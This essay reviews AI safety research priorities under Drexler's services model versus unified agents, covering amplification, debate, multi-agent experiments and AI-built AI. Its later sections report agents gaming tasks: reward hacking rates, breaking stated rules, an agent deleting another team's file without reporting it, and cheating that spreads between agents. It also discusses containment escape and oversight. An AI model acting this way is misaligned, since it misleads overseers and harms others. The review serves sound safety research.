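Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is meant for work that people can no longer judge unaided. *AGISF Week 4*, an introduction to proposals of this kind, presents it as one approach to "factored cognition", which means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. It works roughly as follows:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, and splits it into easier ones.
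2. Copies of a weak AI system answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines the answers into a better one than either the person or the system could give alone.
4. Developers train a new system to produce the combined answer directly.
5. The person starts again with harder questions and the new system.

Suppose every question splits into ten smaller ones, and a problem needs six levels of splitting. Working through the whole tree would require a million small answers. With amplification, each round of training adds a level, so after six rounds a single answer from the latest system should be about as good as the answer from working through the whole tree.

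This is useful under both views. If services prevail, people need to check work by systems that know far more than they do, and dividing the work into small questions gives them something they can check. If unified agents prevail, developers need a way to reward good behaviour that they couldn't recognise on their own.

Shah thought of Drexler's services model as a claim that something like amplification will happen across the whole field without anyone planning it. At any given time, people would be able to do any task that takes one or two levels of splitting into smaller questions, with existing services answering the questions at the bottom. He also thought anyone who believes in factored cognition should expect bounded services to do very well, even at tasks that seem to need an agent. His example was policing, which people might be able to divide into subtasks that no longer look like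 the work of an agent. If they can't divide such tasks, amplification fails and so does much of the case for services.

Ngo was more doubtful about both the services model and amplification. Ngo expected learned structures to have an advantage over designed ones, and thought this probably counted against amplification too, though less than against services. The services model requires each service to do a job that people can identify, whereas amplification can have many intermediate layers that nobody understands, as long as people can do the subtasks at the bottom. This makes amplification more likely to compete with integrated systems, but it also loses some of the transparency that made services attractive.

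Dividing a task also lets errors add up, because a single wrong answer can spoil the combined result. Shah and colleagues warn that context can get lost too, since a system working on a deeply nested part may not know what the whole task is for, and the system that combines the parts may not know how much to trust them. They compare this with the Challenger disaster, in which senior managers didn't take engineers' concerns seriously enough.

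Google DeepMind planned to put most of its effort here into debate, a related method in which two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's answers and a person judges. If one copy's answer is a contract of several thousand pages, the other copy can direct the judge to the few lines that matter. In an idealised model, a judge with limited time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This works because the judge has to follow only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments.

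That result holds only if lies are harder to defend than to refute, which isn't always true. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into a hundred parts, only one of which is false, without either side knowing which. An honest opponent can then only guess, with a one in a hundred chance of being right. Early experiments also had mixed results. Kenton and others found that when debaters had no more information than a weak AI judge, debate did not significantly improve on asking the judge directly. Arnesen and others trained models to win debates, which raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. These experiments used much weaker models than today's, so they are limited evidence of what debate can do now.

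### Two undecided readers

In *Book Review* (2019), a review of Drexler's report on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander read Drexler as advising people to concentrate on misuse and relatively mild failures, such as a bug that crashes a plane. He connected this with another of Christiano's worries, that AI may be naturally better at goals that are easy to measure, like clicks or profit, than at vague ones, like giving a website's users something of real value. If so, AI would strengthen some of society's worst tendencies without helping ordinary people to the same degree, even if no agent went wrong. Christiano wanted safety researchers to make AI as good at the vague tasks as at the measurable ones. Methods like amplification could help, since they give people a way to judge work when there is no simple score.

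Alexander came to no firm conclusion and left three questions open:

- Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and need something like common sense. Can a system have that without being an agent?
- If developers train a general reasoner in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, will they get an agent more easily than a service?
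- People constantly decide what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to try first. Can a system that doesn't make such choices keep up with one that does?

AI agents now routinely make these choices during bounded tasks, which partly answers the last question. Whether they will also acquire goals that outlast the task is still unsettled. Alexander interpreted Drexler less accurately when he wrote that automating all of AI research would be a "weird idiosyncratic project", since Drexler expected developers to automate it.

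In *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, Tobias Baumann (2020) responded to a 2017 draft. He thought Drexler's ideas had "some merit" and liked that Drexler questioned key assumptions, but he thought people should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's texts often suggest.

Suppose one research topic is worth 10 units if services prevail and nothing otherwise, while another is worth 6 units either way. The first is better only if the chance that services prevail is above 60%. People as unsure as Alexander and Baumann should usually prefer the topic that helps in both cases, unless work on agents has enough leverage to reverse the comparison.

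### Preparation besides alignment

The mixed positions so far mostly concern what kind of AI will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start instead from how AI will affect the pace of research. Like Drexler, they expect automated research to greatly speed up technological progress, perhaps fitting a century's worth into a decade. They argue against the "all or nothing" view, on which people either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and let AI solve their other problems.

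Some problems can wait for aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because it will probably come late. They think people should prepare early in three situations:

- The problem arrives before AI can help with it. A small group could use AI to seize a country, for example, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later. This could happen earlier than an AI takeover, since it is easier for AI to take over with the help of people who already have power.
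- The chance to act disappears. Countries may agree on new rules for outer space around 2027, and the last major treaty has lasted nearly 60 years.
- Early work brings useful AI sooner, or gets people to use it. Many civil servants in sensitive jobs can't use the strongest public models, and new procurement rules take time.

Agreements to share power belong to the second kind. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it develops superintelligence first. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. If the value of resources grows with their square root, for instance, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to make the deal.

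Much of their list would suit a world of AI services. They want developers to build AI forecasters, fact-checkers and policy advisers early, which would partly answer Dai's fear that protective services will arrive after dangerous ones. They also want people to decide in advance what an AI system should do in unusual cases, such as when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. They suggest that machine-learning researchers organise soon, because those researchers will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

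Anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely will find these preparations less urgent, since most of them help only if people stay in control. With a 10% chance of takeover they keep about 90% of their value, and with a 90% chance only about 10%. A measure that needs few resources and has few people working on it could still be worthwhile.

### When one kind of safety gets in the way of another

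Work on one risk can make another worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that governments could reduce dangerous competition by merging AI development into a single project, but this would concentrate power in whoever runs it. Legal rights for digital minds might give them less reason to seize power, but might also rule out some alignment techniques.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, find a similar conflict within alignment research. They consider misaligned AI a catastrophic risk, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to cause great harm. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and recommend robustness, control methods and especially good governance. So agent alignment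 research doesn't automatically help in a service-based world, and needs to be accompanied by work on access and misuse.

### Research topics under each outcome

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these arguments. "Services prevail" means that bounded systems do most of the important work, and "unified agents prevail" means that the most powerful systems pursue open-ended goals. The last column rates each topic for someone who doesn't know which outcome to expect.

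| Research topic | If services prevail | If unified agents prevail | Under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying and testing task-focused systems | High | Low to medium, because an agent may behave well only in tests | Medium |
| Limits on information, memory and permissions | High | Medium, until agents can get around them | High |
| Interactions among many AI systems | High | Medium, because agents may cooperate against people | High |
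| Amplification and debate | Medium to high, for work that people can't easily judge | High | High if people can divide the tasks, otherwise low |
| Learned goals and interpretability | Medium, or high if services are opaque | High | High |
| Short-horizon training | High | Medium, mainly as prevention | Medium to high |
| Theory of agents with open-ended goals | Low to medium, as a guide to what to avoid | High if results come in time | Medium |
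| Access limits and detection of misuse | High | Medium, or high if agents obey bad users | High |
| Definitions of open-ended agents and ways to enforce limits on them | Medium, to keep such agents rare | High before anyone builds them, low afterwards | Medium to high |
| AI tools for forecasting and advice | High | Medium if they arrive early | Medium to high |
| Agreements and institutions for sharing power | High | Low if agents take over, high if people keep control | Medium |

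## Whether unified agents will displace systems of services

The value of each of these research topics depends partly on whether services continue to do most of the important work or unified agents take it over. The main doubt about services is Ngo's dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*: powerful services are hard to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

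The services model works only if services can compete in combination while each stays below the greatest power at which developers can still make a single service safe. Research can raise that limit through better safety methods, and it can reduce the power services need to compete through better ways to coordinate them. Rules against open-ended agents also reduce the power needed, since services then face weaker competition. If the power needed stays above the safe limit whatever people do, nobody can make a competitive system safe as a mere service, and agent alignment research has to come first.

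### The argument from end-to-end training

Ngo had several reasons for thinking that n is high. The main one was the success of end-to-end training in machine learning, where developers adjust a whole system according to how well it does the final task, without deciding what each part should do. By 2019, end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks.

Ngo used his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to split between services. Writing it required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that writes essays. Ngo had no objection to modules in general, since the brain has lobes, but nobody specified what each lobe should do. The services model needs parts whose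 jobs people know, and he doubted that people are clever enough to find the best way to divide the work.

Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to merge them into one system, especially if that system can learn new tasks as quickly as people do.

Another argument was that researchers will be biased towards building agents, because people think in terms of individuals with goals. This bias could lead to unified agents even if they don't work better. Anyone who finds the argument convincing has reason to try to change researchers' minds, which was part of Drexler's purpose, but that wouldn't help much if unified systems are more efficient.

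Drexler agreed that end-to-end training is powerful and tends to produce black boxes, but he asked what it would mean to train one system this way for everything. Witty conversation and skilful driving have different inputs, outputs and measures of success, and researchers at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. He expected systems that draw on separate, well-trained abilities to be more robust. A car trained only on road data may not respond correctly when a child chases a ball, because this is rare on roads. A component that learned about people from many settings, including playgrounds, where this is common, would help. Such components could still share internal representations, and developers could train each of them end to end.

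Drexler's other reply was that unified agents have hidden complexity. An agent that improves itself has to do everything AI research does, and an agent that can do any task needs the equivalent of all the services plus some way to coordinate them. If advocates of unified agents assume a breakthrough in machine learning that makes this easy, advocates of services can assume the same breakthrough. He thought people misjudge the effort involved because they start by imagining a single whole and then ask how to divide it. Engineers mostly start with parts, such as vision and planning, and connect them.

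The argument about hidden complexity is still valid, but the argument about transfer now looks much weaker. A language model trained on many kinds of text can converse, translate and write programs. Even the example of the child with the ball now fits Ngo's view about as well as Drexler's, because broad training can give one model knowledge of both roads and playgrounds.

### One model under many services

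In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett revised the services model to account for foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. He still agreed with many parts of the model, perhaps even its core, but thought that Drexler's report had missed the importance of foundation models. He had understood the report to describe companies training a separate model from scratch for each task, so that automation would spread slowly through the economy, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this.

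Training a new model from scratch for each task is wasteful when an adequate model takes something like 10^25 operations. In Barnett's illustration, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Developers could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. So once someone has paid for the general model, nearly all tasks become cheap to automate at about the same time.

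How sudden this would be depends on how much more training separates a model that can automate a few valuable tasks from one that can automate almost everything. Barnett guessed five to ten orders of magnitude more computing power, and expected a fast take-off if five were enough. Even a fast take-off wouldn't look much like the classic story of one agent that outsmarts everybody.

Barnett expected specialised services to survive because they cost less to run. A company can compress a translation model until it does little else, whereas a system that does a chief executive's job may need to be as general as possible. But most services would be built from a handful of models, since few companies can afford to train the best ones.

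Building services from foundation models changes research priorities even if unified agents don't displace those services. A flaw in a foundation model can turn up in every service built from it, so research on the model can fix once what tests of finished services would find repeatedly. People already call much of this research alignment. Governing use becomes somewhat easier, because regulators have only a few companies to watch. There may also be less time between the first useful services and comprehensive ones, which is a reason to prepare defences early.

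Barnett's revision also affects the dilemma, because a company that builds a service on a strong general model has already chosen a powerful component. It may restrict what the service can access and do, but it can't rely on the component being too weak to cause trouble. In the earlier notation, n matters less to the company than whether its model is still below m.

Drexler thought in 2023 that the abstract model still held, since companies were using general models for bounded tasks. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, until they could do the work of an aligned general agent. He expected their failures to be milder because their goals would be bounded and spread over many parts. At that point, a customer might not be able to tell from the outside whether a service or an agent was doing the work.

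### Single agents against teams

Researchers have since begun to measure what it costs to divide work among several AI systems. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest controlled comparison so far. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, once as a single agent and once in each of four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the system simply joins their results together.
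- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents exchange messages.

One model wasn't available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations. The prompts and tools were the same throughout, and a team got no more steps in total than a single agent. The table shows average success rates, with changes relative to the single agent.

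| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | −70% |

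On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while others look at the news and business operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks depend on one another. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent was needed.

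Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that a team tends to help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and tends to hurt above that. If this is right, teams will help with fewer tasks as models improve, and people will use them mainly for work that is still too hard for one agent. That would support Ngo's view. But the rule's statistical basis disappears under a stricter test, and Kim and colleagues offer it as practical guidance, not as a law.

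Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service. They used six fairly small models, with another model simulating the customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Their team had one agent to talk to the customer, a second to work with the database and a third to advise on company policy, which is quite close to how Drexler would divide the job. They fixed their plan in advance, limited how much text the team could generate, and ran about 7,950 conversations.

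The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. It also lost by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit. With no limit on text, the team at best matched the single agent, while generating 5.5 times as much text. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, the benefit one would most hope for from separate roles.

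But this team was flawed. The agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change something, about three quarters of the time it did not do exactly as instructed. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full test on it. They also found that in one case, changing the simulated customer turned the tie into a 10-point win for the team. Their result is good evidence that a plausible design can fail badly, but weaker evidence about teams in general.

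Both experiments compare a single agent with a team of copies of the same model. Drexler's argument for specialisation is about parts with different training, so neither experiment really tests it. A single agent that handles one customer's complaint is also not a unified agent in his sense, since its task ends with the conversation. The tasks are short, whereas Drexler recommended separate roles for jobs like designing a factory, for which there is no comparable measurement.

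Within those limits, the results support Ngo on integration. When each step of the work depends on the last, even the best team of agents performed 39% worse than the single agent, and few companies will accept such a loss for transparency. Safety researchers should probably spend less effort persuading companies to split such work and more on limiting and monitoring one agent that does all of it. For work like financial analysis, companies have their own reasons to use teams of agents, so researchers can focus on making those teams safe.

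Adding a checker also seems better than dividing the whole job. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures as a factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, in which somebody checks the results. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the larger figures don't mean that a team makes 17 times as many mistakes. Yang and Shi cite work by Kang and others in which a purpose-built checker improved an airline agent's reliability by 6 to 12 points. Drexler wanted critics of this kind, and a company can add them without breaking up the agent that does the work.

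In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) make the more ambitious claim that general AI may arrive through societies of agents that can collectively do more than any one model. They point out that major transitions in the history of life, such as the origin of many-celled organisms, were highly social. AI may develop this way, but the experiments show that putting agents in a group doesn't by itself make them more capable.

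### How AI improves AI

Drexler expected AI research to speed up through many tools rather than through one system that rewrites itself. If he was wrong, a unified agent could overtake services quickly, and there would be little time to adjust the research portfolio afterwards.

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views of AI companies' growing use of AI in their research. Some observers think full automation is on its way and could make AI advance too fast for people to understand or control. Others see little more than better software tools.

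Google DeepMind published unusually direct evidence on this question in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, and that code changes in which AI did roughly three quarters of the work rose from about 44% of the total in April to 91% in September. It also reports that about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

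Automating a lot of the work can speed up a project only a little. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project still needs 64% of the original time, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. If people also have to spend longer checking the code, the gain is smaller.

In late November, after Google DeepMind had released four models in five weeks, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug newer ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said people would keep oversight of it.

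His remark is compatible with the October findings, because AI can do a large share of the work without progress speeding up if each advance takes more work than the last. Things may also have changed, since he was talking about models that mostly came out after the safety report.

Figures on code also don't show whether AI can come up with new research ideas. A better test would be to ask AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people have recently found. The models must not have seen that method, or a good score would be poor evidence that they can invent anything.

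The process Google DeepMind describes looks more like Drexler's recursive technology improvement than like a self-improving agent. The gains pass through a company's research process, and people still choose much of the direction. That favours research on oversight, such as ways to check AI-written code and experiments without trusting the AI's own account of them. This research needs to happen while people still understand the work, because the checks depend on them. If the 88% falls towards zero, and the same model plans, carries out and judges the research on its successor, recursive technology improvement will differ little in practice from self-improvement. A researcher who expects this soon should already be working on how to align the model that does the research.

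### Three separate questions

Arguments over whether the services model has failed often conflate three questions: whether one model is general, whether one system acts on its own for long periods, and whether it has lasting goals. A translation service built on a language model uses a general model, but it runs for a few seconds and then has no further goal. A coding agent may work alone for a day and still stop once the program runs. The system in Drexler's example, which maximises the money flowing into certain accounts, has a lasting goal even if it knows little beyond finance.

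| Question | Answer in late 2026 | What a yes adds to the portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Is one model general? | Yes | Work on flaws that many services inherit, and on keeping a general model in a narrow role |
| Does one system act alone for long periods? | Increasingly, though people still steer much of the work | Monitoring, limits on permissions, and ways to stop a system midway |
| Does it hold lasting goals? | Unsettled | The whole classic agenda, including deception, resistance to correction and the pursuit of power |

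The classic alignment agenda applies in full only if unified agents have final goals that concern the future. Drexler pointed out that the standard argument for why an agent will want to preserve itself and gather resources assumes such goals, because a system whose goals don't extend beyond its current task gains nothing by surviving after the task ends.

A specialised system can still be dangerous unless its task is limited in resources as well as in subject. Drexler recalled a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

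Training on long tasks could also give an AI lasting goals. Ngo expected a system of services to need an overseer that assigns the work, and thought developers would have to train it over very long periods so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. Such training might well reward the overseer for caring about distant results. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, which again raises the question of how much performance would be lost. The experiments on teams are relevant, but none lasted long enough to answer this question.

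Even a small chance that the leading systems will acquire lasting, open-ended goals can justify putting the next bit of effort into agent alignment. With the risks of 50% and 5% from the earlier calculation, a chance of just over 9% is enough if agent alignment and work on services are equally tractable. If work on services is ten times as tractable, the chance has to reach 50%. Evidence that models are general, or that they can work alone for a week, should change these priorities only to the extent that it makes lasting goals more likely.

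## Whether reliable services already require alignment

An AI system may pick up an unwanted aim even from training on a short, bounded task, if developers reward something slightly different from what they want. The proposed change in research priorities could therefore be smaller than it appears. Suppose 60 of 100 safety researchers move from agent alignment to service reliability. If 40 of them still have to study why trained models pursue the wrong thing, only 20 have changed their work.

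### Optimisation and narrow behaviour

Safety researchers had often assumed that optimising a system harder makes it more capable in general, and so more dangerous. Drexler replied that this worry applies to open-ended objectives with weak limits on resources. He argued that optimising a system harder for a bounded task should make it narrower, as with a race car, and leave its components no spare time for unrelated activity such as planning world domination.

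The claim holds only if the task is bounded in space, time and scope, and developers penalize the system for the resources it uses and for side effects that people care about. Distant results then add nothing to the system's score, and planning for them wastes computation. Developers can also count computation at well above its market price to keep a system small. Drexler thought these conditions were natural for AI services.

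A simple way to write such an objective is V − λR − μE. Here V is how well the system appears to do its task, R is the resources it uses, E is the harm that developers notice, and λ and μ are the prices they put on resources and harm. Take a coding service that can either write a program properly or use a shortcut that only passes the tests. Both get V = 10. Proper work uses 4 units of resources and does no harm. The shortcut uses 1 unit and does 3 units of harm, of which developers notice a share d. The scores are:

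- 10 − 4λ for proper work
- 10 − λ − 3μd for the shortcut

Doing the work properly scores better than taking the shortcut only if μd is greater than λ, where μ is the penalty on harm, d is the share of harm that developers notice, and λ is the penalty on resource use. If developers notice a fifth of the harm, they have to set the penalty on harm at more than five times the penalty on resource use. Raising the penalty on computation is supposed to keep the system narrow, but it also makes the shortcut more attractive because shortcuts use less computation.

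Drexler's argument is good for ruling out abilities unrelated to the task, at least in systems that developers train for one purpose, but it doesn't rule out easier ways of appearing to do the task.

### Finding every loophole

Donald Hobson, commenting on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, rejected the idea that a narrowly trained system will rarely find strange plans such as breaking out of its box. Hobson thought the box is full of holes and that nobody knows how to tell what counts as a hole.

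Shah replied that, in the world Drexler describes, competence comes from practice. A system would have to attempt an escape several times before getting good at it, and training would discourage the first clumsy attempts because they wouldn't help with the task. Hobson answered that a system that gives up on good plans so easily won't be very intelligent, since people can often see that a good plan must exist, work it out and succeed the first time. He granted that training in small steps probably can't produce most of the really dangerous escapes, but he didn't want to rely on that.

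Another commenter noted that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, could probably become far better than any human without trying to get more computing power from the outside world. The commenter asked how much less bounded a task can be before a program stops focusing only on the task. That seems a more useful question than how many flaws the containment has, because most paid work lacks the complete rules and undisputed score that Go has.

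Shah's reply is fairly convincing about dramatic escapes but fails for small ones. When a coding agent in training stumbles on a shortcut that passes an automatic check, it gets its reward at once, so training reinforces the shortcut and makes the agent better at exploiting checks. Systems that plan while in use, which Shah has doubts about, add to the problem because they may find loopholes that never came up in training.

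Wei Dai's planning service raises a related difficulty because it could answer a request for a cancer cure with a plan that involves deceiving people. Shah suggested that the deception would then be in the plan and not in the service, which should make it easier to spot. He added that people could ask for a plan based on a sensible reading of their request instead of a literal one, though he couldn't say exactly why this would be easier. Dai thought that if designers make such a service safe by making it accept correction, that matters much more than the fact that it is a service. Dai seems right about the work involved, since getting a system to interpret requests sensibly is a large part of what alignment researchers already do.

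### The service that coordinates the others

Even if every specialised service stays within its task, something has to combine them. Ngo's second position in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* rests on the overseer service that would do this, which would be trained on long plans, and on the pressure to remove the people who check it. The overseer would also need a broad understanding of the world to choose good combinations for new tasks. If the services work well, some combination of them can do almost anything, so an overseer with an unwanted goal can pursue it through them. If no combination worked well, people would be using another approach anyway.

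Drexler's argument about optimisation offers little reassurance here, because an overseer's task may not be bounded in time or scope. The job requires broad knowledge and long-term planning, so stronger optimisation would improve the abilities that worry people. A company could limit the overseer to one project with a deadline and a budget, though this might make it perform worse.

The argument that companies will remove human checks is weaker than it looks, because a check that almost never changes a decision can still be worth paying for. If it prevents one disaster in a thousand decisions, it saves money whenever the disaster would cost more than a thousand checks. But a company will count only the costs it bears itself, so Ngo's prediction is most plausible where other people would suffer most of the harm.

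### How often agents cheat

Most of the recent evidence on bounded tasks concerns reward hacking, in which a system passes the check on its work without doing what the check was meant to ensure. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

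The last column below is calculated rather than measured. It gives the chance that the agent cheats at least once in a service made of ten such tasks, assuming the tasks are independent and tempt the agent as much as Gray Swan's do.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
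| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

In one run, somebody asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. There are at least three ways to read this. The agent may have a lasting goal, such as appearing successful, that it brings to every task. The task may have been badly specified, with a reward for free space and none for leaving other teams alone. Or it may have been a poor test, in which the agent had no fair chance to learn that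 the file mattered. Each reading favours different research:

| Reading | Evidence that would support it | Research it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting goal | The same aim appears in unrelated tasks, even at a cost to the task at hand | Learned goals, interpretability, and containing systems that have bad goals |
| Badly specified task | Misbehaviour mostly stops when people state the rule or correct the reward | Clearer instructions, better rewards and better checks |
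| Poor test | Results change a lot with a more realistic test or a better judge | Test design, detection, and studies of real use |

In an intermediate case, badly specified training tasks can leave a model with a habit of taking shortcuts, even in well-specified tasks. This habit isn't a goal, because a system with only the habit won't give up anything now to cheat more later. But developers can't remove it by rewriting one customer's instructions.

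Gray Swan's results fit this in-between case best. All the models faced the same scenarios, so unclear wording or poor design can't by itself explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The models themselves must differ, presumably in their training. The low scores favour Drexler's position, since they suggest that developers can make agents much more reliable without first solving alignment for superintelligent ones. They could also mean that some models recognise tests and behave better in them. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, described what customers need in alignment terms: "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

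### Agents that know the rule

If bad specification explains most cheating, a clear rule should prevent most of it. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested this in *Every Model Cheats* (2026) by running 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and auditing all 1,518 runs. The first prompt had no rule against cheating. The second told the agent to solve the task legitimately, and the third listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

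Without a rule against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Counting only honest solutions, the pass rate was 26.1%. The strictest prompt reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and a prompt against cheating led four models to cheat more.

Spelling out the rule eliminated about three quarters of the cheating, which supports the view that the tasks were badly specified, but a missing rule can't explain the rest. Each combination of model, task and prompt was run only once, so the figures for individual models are rough. Hacking tasks also reward agents for finding a way in that nobody intended, so cheating rates may be much lower for an AI translator or travel agent.

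The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar. AISI defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in its cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts, and when testers asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

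These models understood what people wanted, at least well enough to state the rule, so better instructions won't help much in such cases. Their behavior doesn't establish that they have a lasting goal, because a system that overweights finishing the current task would behave the same way. Drexler could say that such a system's aim is still bounded. The service is unreliable either way, and the remedy is to change the priorities the model learns in training, which is alignment work by any ordinary definition.

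All of these studies have trouble measuring cheating. AISI used an AI monitor that can miss cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its review tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model. Kouremetis mentions that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known, detectable loopholes into its tasks, so detecting cheating doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It also tests whether prompts prevent kinds of cheating that they don't mention. Research on service reliability needs this work whatever the cause of the cheating.

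### From cheating to worse behaviour

A service that sometimes skips a test is a nuisance, but the problem would be of a different kind if learning to skip tests also made the model worse in other ways. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of trouble on higher-stakes ones.

Anthropic studied this in 2026 by deliberately training a misaligned, reward-seeking model. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, says the aim was to find out how bad such a system could get without human intervention. According to Faisal's summary, models that learned to cheat during training later became more seriously misaligned.

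This result is the most direct evidence against treating each service's faults as separate engineering problems. If a fault in one training task changes how a model behaves elsewhere, a team that tests only the finished service can miss the damage. But the researchers deliberately trained the model to be bad, so the result shows that such damage can happen, not how often ordinary training causes it. A broad habit would also explain the result as well as a lasting goal would. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test whether the model gives up reward now to get more later.

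Cheating can also carry over to new problems without any new training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In one experiment, agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, then moved to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work. On the new problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had first seen an empty record.

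Since seeing a cheat doesn't retrain a model, the extra 38 points presumably come from what the agent remembers. Drexler's proposal to restore a component to a saved state after each job should remove them. It would not affect the 32%, or anything a model learned in training, as in Anthropic's study.

### Failures that need more than one agent

Vaid's main results concern groups of agents that shared a record of their submissions, so each could see what its teammates had done. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

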